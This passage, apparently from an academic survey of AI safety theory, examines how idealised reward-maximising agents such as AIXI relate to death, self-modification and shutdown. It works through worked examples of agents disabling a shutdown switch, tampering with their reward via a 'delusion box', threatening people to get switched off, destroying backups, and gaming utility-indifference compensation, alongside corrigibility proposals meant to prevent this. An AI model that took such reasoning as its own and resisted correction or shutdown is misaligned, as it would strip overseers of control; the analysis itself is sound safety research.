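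Wyeth's conclusion about anvils is informal and isn't part of the theorem. He imagines that engineers first tamper harmlessly with a very good physical approximation of AIXI while it can see its own movements. The tampering obeys the laws of physics, so AIXI gives more weight to environments in which physical events in its computer alter its actions. It should then suspect that a falling anvil would alter them permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 forever, and avoid the experiment. It never has to believe that the computer produces its choices.

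The argument is weakest where it moves from harmless tampering to permanent damage, because the agent has recovered from every intervention it has experienced. Whether it expects to recover from being hit by an anvil depends on its prior, as with the untried jump off the cliff. Once AIXI has seen what anvils do to other machines, it would probably infer from physics that the damage would be permanent, but nobody has proved this.

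The theorem also assumes that tampering affects only the agent's actions. Off-policy AIXI needs an accurate record of its percepts to recompute its choices, so the result does not cover damage to memory. Bensinger had raised this problem for the training proposal, arguing that an agent learns little from being tampered with if the tampering makes it forget.

Wyeth also acknowledges that a real machine would compute approximate choices. With more computing power, it might attribute its earlier, worse choices to tampering and conclude that more computing power reduces tampering, though he has not been able to prove this. He suspects that the agent can learn about its physical nature only when something interferes with it, not merely from observing that computers exist.

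### Predicting one's own actions

One way to embed AIXI more fully in its world is to let it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which does this most directly by applying Solomonoff's universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. A hypothesis then gains weight by predicting actions as well as percepts, whereas AIXI learns only from percepts.

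Joint AIXI's own actions need not come from any program in its class, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. In their simple test environment, each action is a bit, and the next percept is a reward equal to that bit. AIXI learns this rule whatever the actions are, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. Infinitely often, it gives the correct percept a probability at least some fixed margin below 1, so the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts goes to zero.

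Normalising the mixture fixes this failure, as it does for the partly regular sequences discussed earlier, if the environment is deterministic and the interaction goes on forever. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

The repaired version of joint AIXI provably learns, but it can represent death only as a death-state. The paper does not discuss this drawback for an agent that might die.

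The negative result also concerns only prediction. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions fail on some sequences of actions, but the agent chooses its own actions and might never choose one of those sequences. They say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments, and their theorems do not settle whether it would damage its own hardware.

Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle so that its class of environments can include agents as powerful as itself. It does not have to treat its own actions as if an adversary had picked them. Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. How it would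 treat damage seems equally unclear, since a model that assumes unlimited computation has no obvious way to represent an agent losing some.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau instead put the agent's program inside the environment from the start, so the environment can read and change it. At each step, an external device, which they assume is infinitely fast, runs whatever code it finds there. The code outputs an action and proposes the code to run next. The environment then returns an observation and the code that will actually run.

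Such an agent can die without any interruption to its percepts. A companion paper by the same researchers had already introduced this kind of mortality: an agent is mortal if a change to its code can leave it unable to pursue its original goal. To study the wish to avoid this, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent. If c_0 is its original code and c_t the code that the environment returns at step t, its utility at that step is

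u_t = 1 if c_t = c_0, and u_t = 0 otherwise

The agent adds up its utility over a fixed number of future steps, weighting each step equally. It has no other goal, so even an improvement to its code counts as death.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) describe a framework in which the environment computes the agent and limits its time and memory. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) contrast this framework with AIXI in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*. AIXI's equation takes it as given that the agent's future versions will maximise expected utility. In Orseau and Ring's framework, those versions are part of the environment and might not, so the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well. In the framework's most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt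 that this version is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) states that an agent's ability to change itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what the change will do and judges the results by its current utility function. The agents of Ring and Orseau meet both conditions, since their original code predicts what any new code would do and scores the outcome by the original utility. An agent that meets them will not casually give up its goal, but if that goal is to receive high rewards, it may still find a way to do so without doing what its designers wanted.

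### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model such a shortcut with a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that replaces the observations the world sends with whatever the agent has specified. In practice, this could mean reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

An agent that maximises reward will use the box to set its reward to 1, the maximum, at every step. It does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let p be its probability that the box is there, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than p, since the reward is 1 if the box works. Not using it is worth less than p · r + (1 − p), even if the agent would otherwise get the maximum in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

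p > 1/(2 − r)

This threshold is about 67% for r = 0.5 and 91% for r = 0.9. The agent may start earlier, because the calculation deliberately favors the alternative.

The box gives the agent unlimited reward only while something keeps programming the box. If the environment can change the agent's code, the main risk is losing that code. Ring and Orseau use this to connect the agent that seeks reward with the agent that seeks only survival. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and say they give proofs where possible. Two of the statements matter most here.

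### A survival agent that stops exploring

According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In the example, action 1 leaves the agent's code intact. Action 0 makes the environment delete the code for one step and then restore it.

Once the agent gives this environment enough weight, it expects to lose a step of survival by trying action 0. It would try the action only if it expected to gain more than that later from what it learned. Once it no longer expects such a gain, it always chooses action 1. If action 0 has since become harmless, or even necessary for long-term survival, the agent will never find out.

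For the details, Ring and Orseau refer to the technique Orseau had used to prove that AIXI stops exploring. The statement is plausible for the same reason that the cautious agent in the gambling example never gambled. It also shows that caring only about survival does not make an agent good at surviving, because an action it refuses to test might be the one that saves it.

### When seeking reward amounts to seeking survival

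Statement 6 says that, in a special case, the optimal agent that seeks reward behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The conditions are demanding:

- Both agents already know the true environment and have nothing to learn.
- The agent has a delusion box and can set its own reward to 1 at every step.
- Using the box costs it no information, because the real observation, including the real reward, still reaches it through another part of the percept.
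- Only two programs can ever run: the original code and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action, keeps itself as the next code, and makes the box output 0.
- Both agents look equally far ahead and give each step the same weight.

While the original code is running, it acts optimally and sets the reward to 1. If the code has changed, the simpleton is running and the reward is 0. Under the two utility functions, maximising reward is therefore equivalent to preserving the original code.

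The timing differs slightly between the two agents. The survival agent's utility at step t depends on c_t, the code returned at that step, while the argument for Statement 6 uses c_(t−1), the code running when the step began. The reward agent's horizon is therefore effectively one step shorter, so the two agents could disagree about an action that affects only the code at the last step they consider. Adjusting one agent's horizon removes the mismatch.

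The restriction to two programs is a more serious limitation. Suppose a third program can run, which sets the reward to 1 forever and does nothing else, and the environment deletes the original code after 10 steps but always leaves the third program alone. An agent that maximises reward over the next 100 steps would let the third program replace it, for a total of about 100 instead of 10, because it protects its code only as a means of getting reward. The survival agent would refuse, because it counts only the steps on which its original code exists.

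An Alignment Forum entry, *Simpleton Gambit*, describes a more direct test. It offers the agent a higher reward than it could get any other way if the agent changes itself so that it can only take some default action from then on. A utility maximiser accepts if the offer is genuine, and does very badly if it misjudges the offer. Under the conditions of Statement 6, the offer cannot arise because the simpleton always receives 0.

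The simpleton's reward of 0 works like the death-state reward in Martin and colleagues. Ring and Orseau use rewards between 0 and 1, but if the original code could earn only negative rewards and the simpleton still received 0, the agent would prefer to become the simpleton.

Ring and Orseau go beyond their special case and conclude that reward-seeking agents with a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also find it reasonable to assume that agents that still have to learn will end up doing the same. They prove neither claim. Statement 5 also raises a difficulty for the second, since an agent that stops exploring early may never learn enough to match the optimal agent.

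Other goals produce weaker versions of the same behaviour. An agent that is rewarded for correct predictions can use the box to give itself predictable observations, but it then can't see threats in the outside world. An agent with a single goal to reach might first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box, since it can't learn anything new about the world from it. It would still protect its code, because it needs the code to go on learning, but survival alone would not achieve its goal.

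### Two meanings of death

Loss of code and the end of percepts can come apart in both directions.

| What happens | Do the percepts end for good? | Has the original code gone? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment deletes the code for one step and then restores it | No | Yes, for one step |
| A better program replaces the code and goes on receiving percepts | No | Yes |
| The code remains intact on a disk that nobody ever runs again | Yes | No |
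| An anvil destroys the computer and every copy of the code | Yes, if nothing else supplies percepts | Yes |

Each definition gives odd results in some cases. A survival agent would reject a harmless correction to a single line of its program, yet could accept sitting unused on a disk if its code still counted as present in the environment. By contrast, if another program took over AIXI's machine and went on receiving rewards, AIXI would not count as dead under its definition.

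The definitions also differ in what the agent can learn. An agent whose percepts have ended never finds out that they have. In the environment of Statement 5, however, the restored code receives a history that includes the step on which it was missing, so it can learn from experience that action 0 deletes it. This works only when the deletion is temporary. If the original code never runs again, it cannot use the record of its removal, and it only reasons from histories in which it is still present.

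## Whether such an agent would resist shutdown

Suppose that someone wants to switch a universal agent off. The argument that it would resist has four premises:

1. The agent expects more reward from continuing than from stopping.
2. It believes that the switch would end its rewards.
3. It can stop people from pressing the switch.
4. Stopping them costs it less than it expects to lose if it does nothing.

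Let V be the value of continuing and D the value of an ending. Let p be the probability that someone presses the switch, q the probability that a press works, and c the cost of making a press impossible. An agent that maximises expected reward will prevent the press when

c < p · q · (V − D)

For a standard universal agent, D is 0. The formula contains only expected rewards, so an agent that meets all four premises will resist shutdown without any wish to live. The dispute is about how often the premises hold.

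### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

The idea that an AI system would protect itself without being told to goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain drives, including one toward self-protection. By drives he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized the point in his instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as staying in operation, because those means would help with a wide range of final goals.

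Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this thesis conflates two claims. Survival may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

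Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the same reasoning to shutdown. Even if staying on would serve one of an agent's goals, whether it would resist shutdown also depends on its other goals and how much weight they carry. An agent that also cares about human preferences might do worse overall by staying on. An argument about existential risk also has to show that agents would resist shutdown in the particular situations where their actions would lead to a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would set back many of the goals they might have.

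This is a good objection to the general argument, but a universal agent's only goal is future reward, so fairness matters to it only if fairness affects its rewards. Designers could add a penalty for tampering with the switch, which would raise c. The penalty deters the agent only as long as the agent expects to receive it, and an agent that can disable a switch may also be able to disable a penalty.

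Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the general claim with theorems about how many reward functions make staying on the better choice. In their model, an agent that shuts down stays in a single state forever, while its other choices leave several states open. Any assignment of rewards to states can be turned into others by swapping rewards between states. Staying on is the better choice under at least as many of these versions as shutting down is.

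Thorstad replies that an agent maximises the rewards it has, not versions in which those rewards are swapped between states. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there. One could object that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, but that would make the number of states a poor guide to what agents will do.

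No such count is needed for a universal agent, because death is worth 0 to it even if the other rewards are swapped. If those rewards are all positive, continuing is worth more than stopping, and if they are all negative, continuing is worth less, as in Theorems 7 and 8. The first premise is therefore better supported for a universal agent with positive rewards than for AI systems in general, but only because of where zero lies on the agent's reward scale.

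### What a request to stop can change

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the task as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. In the setting that Thorstad examines, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects afterward.

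The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by working backwards from its own future choices, and that it does not mind tampering with the button as such. AIXI meets the first two assumptions by construction, and the third unless tampering itself changes the rewards.

*The Shutdown Problem* also argues that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the shutdown button. An endless reward of 0.5 per step adds up to 5 if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and to 50 if it counts 0.99 times as much, so the more patient agent has ten times as much to lose from being shut down.

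Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes an agent that someone has asked to stop. His dog, for example, wants to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about human preferences may not want to defy a request to stop. An agent may also treat the request as evidence, since people who urgently want to stop it have probably seen something going badly wrong.

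Such evidence has only a limited effect on a universal agent with rewards between 0 and 1. V can't be negative, so no evidence can make the agent prefer shutdown. A warning can at most lower V until preventing shutdown is no longer worth the reward the agent must give up to do it. Suppose that prevention means giving up 0.3 in reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and the button is certain to be pressed and to work. The agent then allows shutdown only if it expects less than 0.03 per step from continuing. A catastrophe for humans lowers that expectation only if it also lowers the agent's rewards. Thorstad's reply works better if rewards can be negative, because a serious enough warning can then make V negative.

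### Why a pause need not count as death

The second premise is that the switch would end the agent's rewards. But if people switch the machine off and later restart it with its memory intact, the agent has not died under the first definition of death, and it loses no reward even if the pause is very long. An agent that is sure it will be restarted unchanged has no reason to give up any reward to prevent the pause.

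A little doubt about being restarted can be enough to make the agent resist shutdown. If it values its future at 5, loses 0.3 by disabling the switch, and is certain the switch will otherwise be pressed, resisting leaves it with 4.7. Allowing the press gives it an expected value of 5r, where r is the probability it assigns to being restarted. It therefore resists unless r is at least 94%.

The agent's choice also depends on what it expects people to do during the pause. If it expects them to recalibrate its reward from 0.5 to 0.4 per step, even a guaranteed restart is worth only 4, and it resists. If it expects 0.6 per step afterwards, the restart is worth 6, and it has a reason to bring the pause about. Promising to restart the agent therefore doesn't ensure that it will accept a correction.

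Goldstein and Robinson (2024) also point out a danger in *Shutdown-seeking AI*: before a temporary shutdown, an agent might set up cyber defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is shut down. They are discussing agents that want a temporary shutdown, but an agent that merely tolerates one has the same motive if it values what comes after the restart.

### How growing confidence works in both directions

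The longer a universal agent survives, the safer it believes itself to be. This can make it more or less likely to resist shutdown, depending on which dangers it has survived. The following example does not come from any of the papers.

An agent gets 0.5 per step, its discount factor is 0.9, and disabling the switch costs it 0.3. Someone may press the switch once, before the next reward, and the agent is sure that a press would end its percepts for good. At first it also thinks that other dangers, such as fires and power failures, give it a 10% risk of death at every step. The value of its future then satisfies

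V = 0.9 · (0.5 + 0.9 · V), so V ≈ 2.4

A 10% chance of a press costs it 0.24 on average. This is less than 0.3, so it leaves the switch alone.

After surviving for a long time, the agent estimates its risk from other dangers at practically zero. Now V = 0.5 + 0.9 · V, so V = 5, and the same 10% chance of a press lowers its expected value by 0.5. The agent disables the switch because it has come to expect a longer future, although it has learned nothing new about the switch or the people who might press it. For a more patient agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the same change in belief raises the value of the future from about 4.1 to 50.

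Confidence has the opposite effect if the agent has survived presses of the switch itself. Suppose it starts with Laplace's uniform prior over the chance that a press works, which makes its initial estimate 1/2. After it survives eight presses, its estimate falls to 1/10.

| What the agent believes | Value of its future | Chance of a press | Chance that a press works | Expected loss | Pays 0.3 to disable the switch? |
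|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other dangers kill with 10% probability per step, and the switch works | 2.4 | 10% | 100% | 0.24 | No |
| There are no other dangers, and the switch works | 5 | 10% | 100% | 0.5 | Yes |
| There are no other dangers, and nobody has tried the switch | 5 | 20% | 50% | 0.5 | Yes |
| There are no other dangers, and the agent has survived eight presses | 5 | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | No |

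The agent in the last row tolerates the switch because it no longer believes the switch will shut it down. This is a poor way to secure compliance, since it requires a switch that keeps failing. If each press has a 50% chance of working, an average of only one agent in 256 survives eight presses.

If nobody has ever pressed the switch, staying alive gives the agent no evidence about whether it works, just as never jumping off the cliff gives it no evidence about the fall. Meanwhile, the agent grows more confident of surviving the dangers it has actually faced. Leaving a reliable switch unused for years therefore tends to increase what the agent expects to lose from shutdown, without making it doubt the switch. Watching other machines stop when people press their switches can still raise q, but only if the agent applies the lesson to its own machine, which is the anvil problem again.

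The agent's estimate of p can also fall. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its estimated probability of dying at the next step includes the chance of a fatal press. By the repaired version of Theorem 11, this estimate tends to zero when the percepts come from a safe environment. An agent that has lived for a long time without any sign of a press will hardly expect one, so it has little reason to put effort into preventing it.

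A warning can change this at once. If the agent sees an operator walking toward the switch, its death estimate may jump, as it did for the agent that thought it might die at step 20. The earlier bound on the sum of its death estimates limits how often this can happen. In this example, preventing shutdown is worthwhile for the agent once the estimate exceeds 6%. With a safe counterpart of 100 bits, the estimate can exceed 6% on at most about 1,150 steps on average while the agent leaves the switch alone. However, the agent needs only one such step to disable the switch permanently.

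### An agent that ends itself when it can

Martin and colleagues suggest making all of an agent's rewards negative to create a tripwire, Bostrom's term for a mechanism that stops a system when it shows signs of becoming dangerous. Existing proposals require someone to specify a condition that the system must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around it. An agent with only negative rewards would need no such condition. It would work to reduce its punishments while it had no way to die, but once it became competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself further.

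*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it will shut itself down instead of doing its job if it can. Goldstein and Robinson try to make one useful by putting it in what they call an unfriendly environment, where it cannot shut itself down until it acquires a dangerous ability. For example, if people worry that the agent will learn to hack, they can lock its shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer it access in return for completed tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it will crack the codes and switch itself off.

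The barrier has to match the particular danger, because an agent might learn to deceive people or damage a power grid long before it can break the codes. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that people would have to design the environment around each ability they worry about. They also say their proposal does little about an agent that hides a different goal until after its release, or one whose goals change spontaneously.

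Goldstein and Robinson suggest training the agent by giving it a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button, but they warn that it might come to care about the button instead of the shutdown, and disable the mechanism to keep pressing. AIXI would have every reason to do that, because it receives the reward for each press as a percept, and shutdown would end its percepts. They mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a way to embed the goal more deeply. When all rewards are negative, no reward the agent receives can substitute for shutdown.

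They argue that a shutdown goal has an advantage over most others. An agent whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite sure that it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to check and to make spares. An agent that has shut down can't do this, and it can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it would have to exist to believe anything. The same is true of AIXI, which is alive as long as percepts arrive. But this also means that any percept AIXI receives after trying to end itself is evidence that the attempt failed.

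#### Harm as a way to get switched off

Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an agent that wants people to shut it down has a reason to manipulate them into doing so. The most direct method might be to frighten them. If the agent gets a reward of −0.5 per step and its discount factor is 0.9, its future is worth −5. Any action that makes a permanent shutdown 10 percentage points more likely is then worth 0.5 to it, whether that action is a polite request or a threat.

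Goldstein and Robinson regard this as the main challenge to their proposal but do not think it very serious. One possible answer, suggested to them by a reviewer, is that if people notice the agent trying to disempower them before it shuts down, they can simply let it shut down. That would probably prevent the worst outcomes, as long as people notice in time and can do without the agent. But if people always give in, threats work, and the agent would use them to get past the same barriers that make it useful.

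#### Unsafe ways to die

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an agent with access to a bomb might kill a large part of the population along with itself, and that an agent might try to destroy the whole world because it regards all of its copies as itself.

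A universal agent that counts only its own percepts has no direct interest in copies of itself, but it does have an interest in never being restarted. If it expects a value of −5 after a restart and thinks a restart has a 50% chance of happening, shutting down is worth −2.5 to it instead of 0. It would then have a reason to destroy its backups before shutting itself down, or to obstruct the people who might use them.

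Goldstein and Robinson expect an agent that seeks permanent shutdown to cause less trouble of this kind than one that seeks temporary shutdown, since it has nothing to protect afterwards. They add that an agent that first tries to disempower people risks being stopped, so simply trying to get shut down is more reliable. This argument is persuasive if people normally leave such agents switched off, but if they routinely restart them, simply getting shut down achieves very little, and the agent has more reason to make sure that nobody can restart it.

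#### Attempts that fail

The tripwire must also work for an agent that learns from failed attempts, like the one in the earlier example that gave up after surviving six of them. Each failure makes the agent less confident in the method it tried, and perhaps in similar ones.

In the worst case, the agent comes to believe that nothing it can do will end its percepts. The shift to negative rewards then doesn't change its choices, and it acts like an ordinary agent with positive rewards. The tripwire no longer works, and by then the agent may be very capable. It would no longer stop on its own, though it also wouldn't resist the switch, because it thinks the switch does nothing.

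Goldstein and Robinson discuss an agent that believes it may get only one chance to shut down, but not one that learns from failed attempts to expect further failures. If a method works the first time, the agent doesn't survive to learn this wrong lesson. The agent also keeps its initial beliefs about methods very different from those it has tried. The proposal therefore depends on a reliable shutdown method that the agent cannot use too early and is certain to recognise when it should shut down.

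### Paying the agent to be indifferent

An agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it would avoid most of these problems. The obvious way to build one is to make the value of being shut down, D, equal to the value of continuing, V. Then V − D = 0, and the agent gains nothing by preventing a press of the shutdown button. However, a change in just one of these values would give the agent a preference again.

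In 2015, Soares and colleagues described the wider problem, which they called "corrigibility". Thorstad reports that they wanted agents that tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive or manipulate their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. *Utility indifference* addresses only part of this. It compensates the agent if the shutdown button is pressed, so that the agent gets as much utility as it would have expected without the press.

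The compensation has to change as the agent's beliefs change. In the switch example, a compensation of 2.4, fixed at the start, would be right while the agent feared other dangers. Once the agent has lived long enough to think itself safe, it expects 5 from its future, so a press would leave it 2.6 worse off even with the compensation. If the amount always matches what the agent currently expects without a press, the agent will act as though nobody is going to press the switch.

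Such an agent will not make even a small sacrifice to repair the switch if it breaks, so it fails the third requirement. It may also try to influence when people press the switch. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2, so the agent expects 5. The agent arranges for someone to press the switch whenever the project is worth 2. The switch then goes unpressed only when the project is worth 8, so the compensation for a press is also 8, and the agent expects 8 in every case. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news".

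### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about people overriding an agent's actions, perhaps repeatedly, and then letting it continue. The agent may learn to avoid these interruptions because it receives less reward when they happen. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* groups the paper with work on learning agents that do not resist such changes to their actions, which could include shutting down.

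For example, a warehouse robot might work in either of two aisles. Each trip down the first earns 1, but a supervisor stops half of these trips, and those earn nothing. Each trip down the second earns 0.7 and is never interrupted. A robot that averages over all its trips will value the first aisle at 0.5 and move to the second, away from the supervisor. If it instead learns what each trip would have earned without interruption, it will value the first aisle at 1 and stay there.

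Ordinary AIXI already has this property to some degree. If a supervisor overrides its actions and leaves no other trace in its percepts, it should learn as little about the supervisor as it did about the electrode that moved its arm. Wyeth's off-policy version detects such interference, and it will prevent interruptions if they reduce its reward and it can stop them without giving up much reward. The off-policy change might therefore help AIXI learn that the anvil is dangerous, but it could also lead AIXI to avoid its supervisor.

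Safe interruptibility suits overrides and pauses better than a permanent shutdown. After an interruption, an agent can disregard it when learning from later experience, but after a permanent shutdown the agent has no later experience to learn from. An agent may also expect the switch to end its percepts even if no one has ever pressed it, for example because it has seen other machines stop. Correcting how the agent learns from its own interruptions would not change that expectation.

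### Neutrality about how long life lasts

Thornley's later proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. The agent may have any preferences between two lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. No improvement to a longer life makes the agent prefer it to a shorter one, whereas if the agent considered the two equally good, a small improvement to either would make it prefer that one.

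In a realistic choice, each option leaves some chance of every lifespan, and a neutral agent compares the options one lifespan at a time. Suppose that people will shut an agent down after either one step or three, and that it gets a reward of 0.5 per step, without discounting. If it leaves the shutdown switch alone, it has a 90% chance of lasting one step. If it disables the switch, it loses 0.3 in reward but has a 90% chance of lasting three steps.

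| | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward if life lasts one step | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total reward if life lasts three steps | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Expected reward, using the real chances | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Average with equal weight on both lifespans | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Value if the agent assumes that it will live three steps | 1.5 | 1.2 |

An agent that maximises expected reward disables the switch, but a neutral agent leaves it alone, because disabling it reduces its reward by 0.3 whichever lifespan it gets, and it does not value making the longer lifespan more likely.

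The last row applies the reasoning of normalisation, under which the agent plans as if it will survive. Under neutrality, too, the agent's choices cannot affect the weight it gives to survival, but the agent also plans for short lives, which a normalised agent ignores. In both cases, becoming more confident of survival gives the agent no new reason to resist shutdown.

Thorstad argues that the drawbacks of this neutrality outweigh its benefits. He compares a neutral agent to a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will wish he had kept the money. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for each possible lifespan, but ignores that its actions can change how long it lives.

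Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be neutral in small grid games. As Thorstad explains, they scored neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the possible game lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collects, given the game's length. The agents came close to the maximum on both scores. But if a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, while one that always chooses the long game collects 100, and both get the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

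Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the general arguments have not shown that resistance is likely. The case is stronger for a universal agent with positive rewards, because it always values continuing more than ending. Whether it resists then depends mainly on what it believes about the switch and whether it can keep the switch from being pressed without losing much reward.

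Neutrality could also make an agent reckless. If the agent in the perilous environment were neutral about every kind of ending, and both actions left some chance of every lifespan, it would choose action 2, as it would under normalisation, because that action gives more reward per step. Thornley avoids this by defining shutdown narrowly, as the agent's response to a specific signal. Being hit by a car then doesn't count as a shutdown, so the agent can still make an effort to avoid it.

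In its usual form, AIXI cannot distinguish shutdown from other endings, because its missing probability combines every way its percepts might stop. A designer could replace that probability with two death-percepts, one for endings that follow the shutdown signal and one for all others, and make the agent neutral only about the first. The agent might still become overconfident about surviving fires and power failures as it aged, but this overconfidence would not give it a reason to disable the switch.
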